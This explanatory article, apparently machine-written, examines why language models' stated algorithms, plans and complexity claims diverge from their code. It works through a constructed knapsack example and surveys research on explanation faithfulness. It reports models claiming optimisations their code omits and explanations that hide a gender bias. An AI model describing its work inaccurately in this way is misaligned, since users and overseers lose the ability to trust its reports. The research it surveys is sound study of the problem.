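# Why language models' stated algorithms can differ from the code they write

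## The statement, the program and the computation behind them

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer programs and usually add prose about them. This prose includes the name of an algorithm (a step-by-step method for solving the problem), the reasons for choosing it and an estimate of how fast the program will run. The same process generates the prose and the program, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree. An answer can open with "I will use merge sort", a method that splits a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The code that follows can instead be bubble sort, a much slower method that uses two nested loops to swap neighbouring items until everything is in order. Both return the same sorted list, so a test that checks only the output will pass either one.

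*GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (2022) describes the programs that Copilot, GitHub's code-completion tool, wrote when asked for quicksort. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, and then repeats the procedure on each side. One of Copilot's programs did this. Another, which had a bug, made the split but then called Python's built-in sort function on each part, so a different algorithm did most of the sorting. The name "quicksort" came from the request, and an answer that repeated it would have misdescribed the second program.

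Cases like these involve three separate things. The *stated algorithm* is the method the model's text attributes to the program. The *program* is the code the model outputs. The *computation* is the arithmetic the model's neural network performs while producing the text and the code. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about the program as evidence about the computation.

The program is the easiest to examine, since anyone can read it, run it and time it. In *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore inspect the code instead of trusting the model's account, and they find models that commit to an optimisation in writing and then leave it out. Even so, deciding which algorithm a piece of code uses takes some judgement. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) used a language model as a judge to name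 the technique that each problem seemed to call for, then the technique that the code used. The two matched in 358 of 444 cases (80.6%) on short programming exercises and in 114 of 187 (61.0%) on harder, competition-style problems. Some of the mismatches may be valid alternative solutions, because the judge guessed the expected technique from the problem statement. The results also depended on the choice of judge, with one model's score on the short exercises falling from 82.2% to 69.9% when the judge came from another company.

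### Writing a sort and doing a sort

When a model writes a sorting routine, the sorting happens later, on whatever machine runs the program, and the model takes no part in it. The list may not even exist when the model writes the code. So when a model writes "I use merge sort", it is loosely saying that the program uses merge sort, and reading the code shows whether that is true.

"I chose merge sort because the input is large" is a claim about why the model wrote the code. Reading the code can't show whether it is true, because a model that answered every sorting request with merge sort would have written the same code. Testing the claim means varying the input size given in the request, collecting many answers, and checking whether the choice of algorithm changes with the size.

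A model can also sort a list directly, without writing code. In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) gave seven models shuffled lists of up to 256 items and told them to return only the sorted list. The order was usually close to right, but on long lists all the models dropped some items and added others that weren't in the original. If one of them had returned a correct list and then written "I used merge sort", that would have been a claim about its computation, with no program to check it against. The output occasionally reveals how a model sorted. When asked to put number words such as "one" and "three-thousand" in alphabetical order, OpenAI's o3-mini often returned integers in numerical order, so it had clearly used the words' meanings.

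Networks that produce the same correct output can compute it in different ways. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks, of the same general type as language models, to sort 16 numbers. The networks had two attention layers (attention is the component that draws information from earlier positions in the text) and reached perfect accuracy at that length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks sorted as before, while others failed on almost every list. The networks that needed both layers could also sort lists much longer than 16 numbers. Those that needed only the first could not, and they failed even on short lists of consecutive integers. The two groups differed only in the random starting values of their weights, the adjustable numbers that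 training sets. A sorted list of 16 ordinary numbers would not have shown which group produced it. These networks are tiny and cannot describe themselves, so the experiment shows only that such a difference is possible and gives little evidence about which mechanism a large model uses.

### How the words and the code come out

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a loop:

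Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the user's request, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". The model takes in all the text so far, produces one more token, adds it to the end and starts again. Only the text passes from one round to the next. Models do store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the text. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory is wiped every ten seconds, and who can add only one word in that time.

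When a model states a plan before writing code, the plan is already part of the input when it reaches the first line of code, so the plan can influence the code. The user's request, any examples in it, and patterns learned from code in the training data can also influence the code, and they may lead to a different algorithm. The loop has no step that compares the finished code with the plan, unless the model writes such a check or a surrounding tool supplies one.

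Many current models also write out a long stretch of working, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they give an answer. This tends to improve the answer, probably because each round of the loop can do only a limited amount of work, and later rounds can build on intermediate results that have been written down. A trace can help in this way without explaining anything. Levy and colleagues give the example of a procedure for the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. The procedure writes down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 on the way to 42. It needs every one of those numbers, but the list does not contain the formula that produced them. From this and from earlier experiments, they conclude that reasoning traces are not faithful explanations. Some researchers would find that conclusion too strong, partly because researchers disagree about what "faithful" should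 mean.

### Running time and memory

Programmers describe the speed of an algorithm with O( ) notation, which shows how the work grows as the input grows. If n is the number of items, a running time T(n) is O(n²) when, for some constant c, T(n) stays below c·n² for all sufficiently large n. The notation ignores constant factors, including the speed of the computer. Unless an answer specifies otherwise, it refers to the worst case, meaning the input of a given size that takes longest. Bubble sort takes O(n²) time and merge sort O(n log n). For a million items, n² is a trillion, whereas n log n (with logarithms to base 2) is about twenty million. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that pass all their tests and then fail in production, because the tests were small and the real data run to millions of records.

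*Time complexity* is this growth in running time, and *space complexity* is the growth in memory use. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Merge sort in its usual form needs O(n) extra memory for the merging, while bubble sort needs only O(1), a fixed amount however long the list. Space complexity can also depend on how an algorithm is written. A table in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) gives insertion sort O(1) space if it is written as a loop and O(n) if it is written as a function that calls itself, since every unfinished call takes up memory.

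One can work out these growth rates by reading the code or estimate them by experiment. The experimental estimate, called the *measured complexity*, comes from running the program on larger and larger inputs and fitting a curve to the time or memory it uses. Chambon and colleagues built a tool that does this for Python programs, and it agreed with human labels in 84% of cases for running time and 82% for memory. A poor choice of inputs can make the estimate inaccurate.

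Maveli and colleagues timed programs for graph problems, where the input is a network of points joined by edges. On networks dense with edges, an efficient program and a slower one can be hard to distinguish because their running times differ only by a logarithmic factor. On sparse networks with n points, the efficient program's time grows roughly in proportion to n and the slower one's in proportion to n². They also compared ten models' versions of Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. Four were fast and six were slow, and each group behaved much like a legitimate implementation written by people. All ten programs may be correctly called "Prim's algorithm", but a single stated running time for all ten would be wrong for some.

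### Accurate, faithful, plausible

An *accurate description* correctly states what the program does, however the model came to write it. A *faithful explanation* reports what led the model to its output. A *plausible explanation* is one that people find convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating faithfulness from plausibility. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Accuracy is easier to judge because the reader can check the description against the code.

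Suppose a model says it wrote merge sort because the input is large. If the code really is merge sort, the description is accurate. But if the model writes merge sort just as often for a list of five items, the size of the input didn't affect its choice, and the explanation is unfaithful. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a hiring question in *Walk the Talk?*. Asked to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time, citing age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped the two candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model still preferred the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time, and its explanations didn't mention gender in either case.

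Conversely, a model's statement can be faithful to the computation behind the code but wrong about the program. Suppose a model sets out to make lookups fast, but writes code that stores every item it has seen in an ordinary Python list, which the computer has to search from the beginning each time. The statement "I stored the items so that lookups would be fast" may faithfully report what shaped the code, but it is false as a description of the program. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model can get an answer wrong and still explain faithfully how it got there.

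A statement's plausibility is independent of whether it matches the program or the computation behind it. A fluent description of merge sort, placed under a bubble sort, will satisfy a reader who does not check the code. The explanation "I used a heap because your file is called heap.py" sounds silly but could be true. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that training favours plausible explanations, since models learn from human writing and then from human feedback, and both encourage text that resembles human reasoning.

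Language models seem able to give a faithful account of their own computation at least some of the time. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that specially trained models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, including more capable ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models corrected about a third of their wrong predictions about the best models' behaviour after seeing those models' explanations. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a faithful account is impossible, because an explanation is another run of the model, with no access to a record of how the earlier run worked. Sarkar does seem right that users often do not need a faithful account, since someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mostly wants to know what the formula does.

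It is unclear how much of this is real self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) finds that, in the tests it covers, a simple classifier that sees only the input does as well as the model reporting on itself, so passing those tests does not require access to the model's internal state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall results mixed. A model can also describe itself correctly without inspecting its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to.

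### Where an answer describes its code

Statements about the code turn up at four points in a typical answer, and their position limits what they can explain.

- **The plan** comes before the code, sometimes with a reasoning trace before it, so it can have helped to cause the code. If the program does not implement the algorithm in the plan, the result is a *plan-code mismatch*. If the method changes partway and the text never acknowledges it, as when a solution to the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit) starts out with a two-dimensional table and ends with a single row, that is a *silent revision*.
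- **Comments** sit among the lines of code. One that stands above a loop is already part of the input when the model writes the loop, and works as a small plan. One at the end of a line describes code that already exists.
- **The complexity line** gives time and space in O( ) notation, usually after the code. It can be wrong even when the name of the algorithm is right.
- **The closing summary** comes last and cannot have caused the code above it. When it gives reasons, it is a *post-hoc explanation*, one composed after the output. The model could base it on the code, which is now part of the input, but the plan is still there as well, and a summary that follows the plan will repeat any claim that the code failed to carry out.

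## A dynamic programme whose description changes halfway

A program for the knapsack problem can easily differ from its description, because several standard solutions differ from each other by only a few characters. Given n items, each with a weight and a value, the task is to find the highest total value that fits in a knapsack that can carry a total weight of W. In the 0/1 version, the knapsack can hold at most one of each item.

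Trying every combination works for short lists, but n items allow 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 items and more than a quadrillion for 50. *Dynamic programming*, a method that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, avoids trying them all by solving smaller versions of the problem first, storing the answers and using them to solve larger ones.

### Filling a table

The smaller versions of a knapsack problem use only the first few items and a smaller capacity. Let dp[i][w] be the highest value that the first i items can give when the capacity is w. Item i has weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, and there are two things to do with it. Leaving it out gives dp[i−1][w], the best result from the earlier items. Packing it earns vᵢ and leaves a capacity of w − wᵢ for the earlier items. The entry in the table is the better of the two:

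dp[i][w] = max(dp[i−1][w], dp[i−1][w−wᵢ] + vᵢ)

If the item weighs more than w, the only option is to leave it out. With no items or no capacity, the value is 0. A formula like this, which computes each entry from earlier ones, is a *recurrence*. The University of Chicago course notes *Dynamic programming* derive the running time from the recurrence. The table has about n × W entries and each takes a fixed number of operations, so the total is O(nW). The values don't have to be whole numbers, but the weights do, because the program uses them to find positions in the table.

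Take two items, a light one (weight 2, value 3) and a heavy one (weight 3, value 4). The table for capacities up to 5 is:

| Items allowed | w = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Light and heavy | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

At capacity 5, packing the heavy item adds 4 and leaves room for 2, where the row above has a value of 3, so the total is 7. At capacity 4, packing it leaves room for only 1, where nothing fits, and the best total is 4.

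Both terms of the recurrence come from row i−1, which the program filled before it considered item i, so the program can't pack the same item twice.

### One row instead of a table

Each row depends only on the row above it, so a program can keep a single row and overwrite it once for each item:

dp[w] = max(dp[w], dp[w−wᵢ] + vᵢ)

The order of the updates now matters. To update position w, the program reads position w − wᵢ. If the loop runs downward from W, the program has not yet overwritten that position, so its value still excludes item i. If the loop runs upward, the value may already include item i, and adding vᵢ packs the item again.

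cp-algorithms' *Knapsack Problem*, a page on a reference site for competitive programmers, states the condition that the downward loop preserves. Just before the program updates capacity j for item i, every position above j holds its new value and every position below j holds its old one.

The upward loop correctly solves a different problem, the *complete* knapsack, in which the packer can take any number of copies of each item. In two dimensions, the recurrence for that problem is:

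dp[i][w] = max(dp[i−1][w], dp[i][w−wᵢ] + vᵢ)

The recurrences for 0/1 and unbounded knapsack differ only in the last term, which reads from row i−1 for 0/1 knapsack and from row i for unbounded knapsack. If the program keeps a single row, the update rule is the same for both problems, and only the direction of the loop differs. cp-algorithms warns that looping upward is incorrect for 0/1 knapsack. A program that keeps both the previous and current rows can loop in either direction and still use only O(W) memory.

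### A plan in two dimensions and code in one

The following answer is a constructed example, not the output of a model. The request is for a Python function that solves 0/1 knapsack. The plan promises a table dp[i][w] with a row for each item, gives the 0/1 recurrence, and adds that the program uses each item at most once and takes O(nW) time and O(nW) space. The code is:

```python
def knapsack(weights, values, W):
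    dp = [0] * (W + 1)
    for i in range(len(weights)):
        for w in range(weights[i], W + 1):
            dp[w] = max(dp[w], dp[w - weights[i]] + values[i])
    return dp[W]
```

The code departs from the plan in two ways. It keeps one row instead of a table, which would be harmless if the capacity loop ran downward. It also runs that loop upward, which is a bug. A correct one-row program would use `range(W, weights[i] - 1, -1)` in the inner loop.

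Suppose someone tests the function with the light and heavy items and a capacity of 5. The row changes as follows:

| After processing | w = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light item | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Heavy item | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The error appears while the program is processing the light item. The program writes 3 at position 2. At position 4, it reads the 3 it has just written and adds another 3. This gives 6, the value of two light items, although there is only one. The heavy item then raises position 5 to 7, which is the correct answer. Position 4 is still wrong, but the test passes because the function returns only the value at the last position.

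With a capacity of 4, the function returns 6 instead of 4. With a capacity of 6, it packs three light items for a value of 9, although the two items together are worth only 7. For these items, 5 is the only capacity above 3 at which the faulty program is right. With a downward loop, the row would be 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 after the light item and 0, 0, 3, 4, 4, 7 after the heavy one, as in the two-dimensional table.

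A small set of tests can easily miss a fault like this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OJBench*, collected 232 programming contest problems, with an average of about 32 tests each. Every model's score fell as they increased the number of tests, because some programs that passed a few tests failed later ones. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, ran each program on at most three public tests and acknowledge that a full set would probably lower the pass rates they report.

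### Which claims survive the switch

Some of the plan's claims hold for the one-row program and others don't. It helps to compare the faulty code with the correct one-row version:

| Claim in the plan | One row, downward loop | One row, upward loop |
|---|---|---|
| It uses each item at most once | True | False |
| It returns the best value | True | False for some inputs |
| Time grows as n × W | True | True |
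| Memory grows as n × W | False: it grows as W | False: it grows as W |
| The stored values show which items to pack | False | False |

The last claim is not in the plan's text, but a reader could reasonably infer it from the description of a full table. In the example, the bottom-right entry is 7 and the entry above it is 3, so the heavy item must be in the knapsack. Subtracting its weight leads to capacity 2 in the row above, where the entry is 3 and the one above it is 0, so the light item is in too. A one-row program has overwritten the values this search needs, so it would have to store the choices separately.

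The running time is still O(nW) because the program goes through every capacity for each item. The stated running time is therefore correct even for the version that returns wrong answers, so a reader who checks only the running time will not find the bug.

The single row needs far less memory than the full table. With 1,000 items and a capacity of 100,000, the table has about 10⁸ cells and the row about 10⁵. At eight bytes per cell, the table takes roughly 800 megabytes and the row less than one. The plan's O(nW) memory bound is still formally true of the one-row program, since O( ) notation gives an upper limit, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether the program will fit on a small machine.

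A more detailed plan would not necessarily prevent the bug. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model a state, an action, a transition, a Bellman equation (the recurrence) and a boundary condition, with an instruction to follow them strictly. The prompt does not list the order in which the program fills the cells as a separate item. The recurrence makes a suitable order fairly obvious for a two-dimensional table, but for a single row, the order determines which of two problems the program solves. A plan that gives only the one-row update rule therefore does not specify which problem to solve.

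### Why O(nW) is not polynomial

The program does not run in polynomial time with either the table or the single row, although an answer may say it does because O(nW) looks like a polynomial. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time stays below some fixed power of the length of its input, meaning the number of digits needed to write the input down.

A capacity of 100,000 takes 17 binary digits. Adding ten more digits barely lengthens the input, but it can make the capacity, and so the number of steps, about a thousand times larger. In general, b binary digits can express capacities up to 2ᵇ − 1, so the running time for n items can grow in proportion to n × 2ᵇ, which is exponential in b. The number of items doesn't cause this problem, because each extra item adds its own weight and value to the input.

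Computer scientists call such running times *pseudo-polynomial* because they are polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits. The method works well when W is moderate but badly when W is huge. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for every 0/1 knapsack problem, and finding one would resolve a well-known open question in mathematics by proving that P = NP.

### Published examples

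Researchers have published real cases that resemble parts of the constructed answer. In *OJBench*, Wang and colleagues examined how the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B failed on one hard algorithmic contest problem. The model restated the requirements many times and developed a nearly correct approach, but then misjudged whether the approach would work and settled on a wrong strategy. Its code also did not match the approach it had proposed, though the failure had begun before the model wrote any code.

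Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 people examine the reasoning of six models on 100 programming tasks. One fault they list is "claim-implementation mismatch", in which a model announces one approach and carries out another in later steps. Their example fits this label poorly, because the model's plan conflicted with the task rather than with its later steps. The model planned to mark shared values on a chart with vertical lines when the chart needed horizontal ones.

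Another of their examples is closer to an unannounced change of method. In its second step, a model described converting any input list to an array, applying a Fourier transform (which breaks a signal into frequencies) and plotting the result. Its third step added an early exit for empty lists. The annotators marked the third step as incoherent because it contradicted the second. The change may well have improved the program, just as replacing a table with a single row can.

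Models also switch between approaches openly in their reasoning. One model, asked to count the brackets in a table of data, alternated between converting the whole table to text and searching it cell by cell, and it considered several search patterns before choosing one. Xue and colleagues classed this as overthinking. They had asked all the models to set out their reasoning in numbered steps, so the traces may be tidier than they would have been without that instruction.

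### Four explanations of a switch

If a real model had written the knapsack answer, we could explain the change from two dimensions to one in at least four ways. These explanations differ mostly in what they predict the model would do in other circumstances.

An *acknowledged correction* is the easiest to recognise. Between the plan and the code, the model states that it has changed the method, perhaps by noting that one row is enough. Later statements should then match the new method, with a space claim of O(W) and possibly a remark about the direction of the loop. The constructed answer contains none of this, but a real model might state the change in a reasoning trace that the user cannot see. Wang and colleagues chose Qwen3-235B-A22B for their *OJBench* case study because the internal reasoning of closed models was inaccessible.

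In a *silent revision*, the model starts out following the plan, so the answer could contain traces of the old method, such as a full table that the code creates but never uses, or a comment that mentions row i−1. The constructed program has no such traces, since its first line already creates a single row, but the model could still have changed methods between finishing the plan and starting the code. If the reason for the change was to save memory, silent revisions should be more common when the request sets a tight memory limit.

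The third possibility is that the model blends two familiar solutions. Knapsack is a textbook problem, so a model has probably seen many solutions of each kind during training, and the two kinds share most of their lines. A program could begin like one and continue like the other. In that case, errors should cluster at the few places where the solutions differ, such as the direction of the loop, and should be rarer on problems without well-known variants.

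Even then, it would not be clear which solutions the model had blended. The faulty six-line program has the same loops and update rule as the correct solution to the complete knapsack problem. Deleting the first index from the two-dimensional program, where an upward loop is correct, also produces the same code.

The fourth possibility is *a plan that the code never used*. The model would have written the one-row program even without the plan. If so, deleting or replacing the plan should leave the code unchanged, apart from the ordinary variation between runs.

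Jha and Jha report a result that counts somewhat against this as a general account. They gave two models 315 contest problems, once asking for only code and once asking for a detailed plan and a proof before the code. GPT-4o solved 145 problems without the plan and 116 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, solving 196 without and 200 with. Jha and Jha suggest that GPT-4o often wrote a flawed argument, which then "appears to bind" the code. GPT-4o's drop suggests that writing the plan affected its code, but it doesn't show that the code implemented the plan, because the experiment didn't alter the plans and the scores record only whether the programs passed.

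The upward loop may also need a separate explanation from the single row, because a model can follow a sound plan and still make a mistake in the code. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem for which the small model Qwen3-8B wrote a good plan: sort the numbers, then count how often each one is the smallest or largest in a short selection. Qwen3-8B's own code for this plan was wrong. Another small model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, turned the same plan into a correct program, although it had failed both without a plan and with its own plan, which was a dynamic programme. So the plan was usable, and the mistake was in Qwen3-8B's code. This is a single case, and both models had any optional reasoning mode switched off, but a similar mistake could produce an upward loop under a good knapsack plan.

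A single transcript can show that the plan and the program differ, and whether the visible text mentions the change. It can't show why they differ, because a silent revision, a blend and an unused plan could all produce the same answer. More than one of these explanations may also be true, for instance if the plan led the model to choose dynamic programming but the single row came from habit. Models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request might produce a downward loop the next time. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs many answers to the same request, including some generated after the plan has been edited or removed. Asking the model why it switched would only add a post-hoc explanation, which could be wrong.

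## How often the code departs from the plan

To measure how often code departs from a plan, researchers have to decide what each plan requires and whether the code does it. Both decisions are hard to automate, and the published rates depend heavily on how researchers make them. The most direct measurement comes from Lu and colleagues, who used their PatternBench optimisation tasks to test how often nine models planned an optimisation in their traces but left it out of the code. The rate ranged from 7% to 39%, depending on the model and the method of checking.

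### A benchmark of slow programs

PatternBench has 1,244 tasks. In each, the model must write a faster version of a working but slow C function. Lu and colleagues paired every slow function with a fast, hand-written version and a description of the change between them. In a typical task, a loop calls a time-consuming function on every pass although the result never changes. The fix, known as *hoisting*, is to make the call once, before the loop starts.

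Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, make many such improvements automatically. Lu and colleagues therefore compiled both versions and kept a task only if the fast one was still measurably faster. For example, a compiler can't move a call to a function in a separate file out of a loop, because each call might have some other effect. Of the tasks, 569 need one kind of change, such as a better algorithm or a different data layout, and the other 675 need two or three.

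Each answer goes through two tests. The first runs it on nine sets of inputs and compares its outputs with those of the reference version. The second is a *structural checker*, a program that parses the code into a tree of nested parts (a loop, the statements inside it, the calls inside those) and searches the tree for the expected change. *Pattern-Driven LLM Code Optimization Benchmark*, from the GitHub account wlu03, states that for hoisting, the expensive call must no longer appear inside any loop.

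Lu and colleagues call the share of answers that pass both tests "optimization faithfulness". It measures whether correct code matches a target that the researchers chose, not whether the model explains its code faithfully. A model that explained nothing could score 100%, so "match rate" is a less confusing name. When the prompt named the target, the match rate was 70% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, and 2% for a very small DeepSeek model.

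### Promised in the trace, missing from the code

The match rate doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its plan. For reasoning models, Lu and colleagues also measured *claim-without-doing*, in which the model commits to the expected optimisation in its trace but leaves it out of the final code. They removed draft code from the traces and counted only explicit commitments, because a keyword search would have counted the drafts too, and a model may mention hoisting only to reject it. The structural checker and a language model judge then separately assessed the final code for 418 to 548 traces per model.

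| Model | Committed | Missing from code (checker) | Missing from code (judge) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.5% | 24.4% | 23.8% | 0.08 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89.7% | 26.1% | 7.4% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.2% | 26.9% | 23.4% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.5% | 28.5% | 24.6% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 33.9% | 21.1% | 0.07 |
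| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.4% | 34.9% | 17.5% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 36.5% | 27.8% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.8% | 38.9% | 18.0% | 0.18 |

The checker and the judge rank the models differently. QwQ-32B has the lowest rate of missing optimisations according to the checker but the third highest according to the judge.

The last column gives *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

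κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each chose verdicts at random in its usual proportions. κ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

The checker and the judge flagged almost the same share of QwQ-32B's traces, 24.4% and 23.8%. Two raters flagging at random at those rates would agree about 63% of the time, mostly because both would pass most programs. If all three figures cover the same traces, a κ of 0.08 means that the two methods agreed about 66% of the time. Both would then have flagged the same trace in only about 7% of cases, and at least one would have flagged about 41%. The two published rates therefore can't serve as upper and lower limits on the true rate. Lu and colleagues call their result an exploratory range because the agreement is so weak, and they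 leave human checks of the verdicts to future work.

It is also unclear whether the models chose the optimisation themselves. PatternBench uses three prompts, one of which names the target, and Lu and colleagues don't report which prompt produced these traces. If the prompt named hoisting, a stated plan to hoist the call might only have repeated the request, and commitment rates of around 90% or more would be unsurprising. The code would still contradict the trace, but the model would have departed from an instruction as much as from its own plan. If the prompt didn't name the target, the models recognised it nearly every time, which would be hard to reconcile with how much naming the target raises the match rate.

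The traces may also be incomplete. Five of the nine models are Google's closed Gemini models, and *ISA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from programming games, notes that closed models show only limited, edited versions of their reasoning. The editing could remove a passage in which the model acknowledges a correction.

### What the checker and the judge get wrong

The checker can reject good code. Suppose a model leaves the slow call inside the loop but saves the result on the first pass and skips the call afterwards. The call runs only once, as it would after hoisting, but the checker rejects the code because the call still appears inside a loop. A model may also find a different optimisation that works just as well. That would be a real mismatch if the trace had described hoisting, but the code would still be optimised.

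The benchmark's results cover 55,980 attempts by 15 open-weight models. About 30% of the attempts produced programs that ran more than 1.5 times as fast as the original, and in more than a third of those, the checker did not find the expected change. Some tasks had no checker of their own, at least in an earlier version of the benchmark, where about 14% of attempts went through a coarse substitute test that, according to wlu03, they could hardly pass.

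Lu and colleagues therefore describe the match rate as a lower bound, which would mean that the checker overstates how often models claim to do something their code doesn't do. But a checker can also pass code that it should reject. An earlier scoring script wasn't given the list of changes each multi-part task required, so it used a general text search instead and passed 58% of those programs. With the list, it passed 33%. The project corrected this fault, but Lu and colleagues have not yet measured how often the current checkers wrongly pass or fail a program.

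A model judge can accept an unusual implementation that a fixed rule would reject. But Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) note in *ISO-Bench* that such judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output, and that misleading remarks can sway them when they evaluate code. For example, the comment "hoisted out of the loop" might lead a judge to accept code in which the call is still inside the loop. Such comments could be one reason the judge found fewer mismatches than the checker for all nine models, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

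Judges seem more reliable when they have a correct solution to compare with. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro whether models' plans for programming contest problems were correct, and gave it an expert's explanation of each problem's solution. Gemini agreed with a human expert on 18 of 22 plans (κ = 0.61). The sample is small, and judging whether a plan is correct is a different task from judging whether a program carries it out.

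The expert also compared the techniques named in the models' plans with those in the official solutions. GPT-5's techniques matched on 7 of 11 problems and DeepSeek-R1's on 6. Some plans with different techniques were correct, and some with the same techniques were wrong. So a checker that tests only for an expected technique can misjudge both plans and programs.

### Recognising a method and carrying it out

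If the code lacks an optimisation, the model may have missed the opportunity, or it may have seen it and failed to make the change. The code could have departed from a plan only in the second case. PatternBench's three prompts help separate these cases. The generic prompt contains only the slow function and a request to optimise it. The taxonomy-guided prompt adds a list of the seven categories of optimisation, and the pattern-aware prompt names the category and describes the exact change.

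Across 22 models, the match rate averaged 35.5% with the generic prompt and 45.6% with the target named. Recognition therefore accounts for about ten percentage points on average, and more in some models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gained 20 points, which suggests it could make many of the changes but often failed to identify them as necessary.

Even when the prompt described the target, more than half of the attempts still failed to match it. The checker probably missed some valid solutions, so the true share of failures to carry out the change is smaller. The effect of naming the target is also uncertain. In the earlier run with 15 open-weight models, the match rate was 30.0% with the generic prompt and 33.8% with the target named. Naming the target can also lower the pass rate, as it did for Qwen3-32B in that run, from 64% to 52%.

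Lu and colleagues also trained some of the models on pairs of slow and fast programs. The match rate of the smallest, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, rose from 29% to 96% on new variants of familiar tasks. The researchers interpret this increase as better execution, but the training pairs would also teach a model which changes to look for.

Hadhoud and colleagues found a similar division in programming contests. They gave 19 models 83 problems, with and without the official explanation of the algorithm. The explanation raised the average share of problems solved from 23.2% to 37.7%. It raised GPT-5's share from 67.5% to 83.1%, so GPT-5 still failed about one problem in six when given a correct algorithm from an expert.

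Code can fail to carry out a plan because the model can't write the programming language, not because it switched to a different method. In *ISA-Bench*, 14 open-weight models wrote programs for games that each have their own small programming language, and GPT-5.5 scored the plan and the code separately from 0 to 3. In two of the five games, plans scored nearly a full point higher than the code on average, but more than 80% of the first attempts in those two games weren't valid programs. In a game about wiring up logic gates, where the models handled the language much better, the average gap was only 0.06.

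The match rate on PatternBench also varied widely with the kind of change. When the target was named, the average was 70% for code whose clumsy structure hid a fast form, 62% for removing redundant work, 42% for tasks that combined several changes, and 34% for changes of data structure. Lu and colleagues attribute the two lowest rates to the amount of coordination these rewrites need.

Suppose a program stores a thousand particles as records, each with a position, a velocity and a mass. To add up the masses, the computer has to skip over the positions and velocities. Storing each property in its own array would let it read the masses one after another. A plan can describe this change in one sentence, but the code has to allocate memory differently and change every line that reads or writes a particle, whereas hoisting usually means moving a single call. If any line still uses the old layout,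 the program may fail.

Tasks with several changes also give the model more chances to leave something out. The seven single-change categories had an average match rate of about 57%. If a program needed two such changes and each succeeded independently at that rate, both would succeed about 32% of the time, so a rate of 42% is not surprisingly low. Lu and colleagues report that failures in the harder categories are often partial or inconsistent rewrites. A yes-or-no measure scores a program that follows most of its plan the same as one that ignores the plan completely.

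### Sound reasoning and failing programs

An older study, *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared reasoning with test results instead of with the structure of the code. It collected 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all released in late 2024 or early 2025. Each model attempted 230 Python functions from the CoderEval benchmark and 111 feature requests from SWE-bench, which asks models to change existing software projects.

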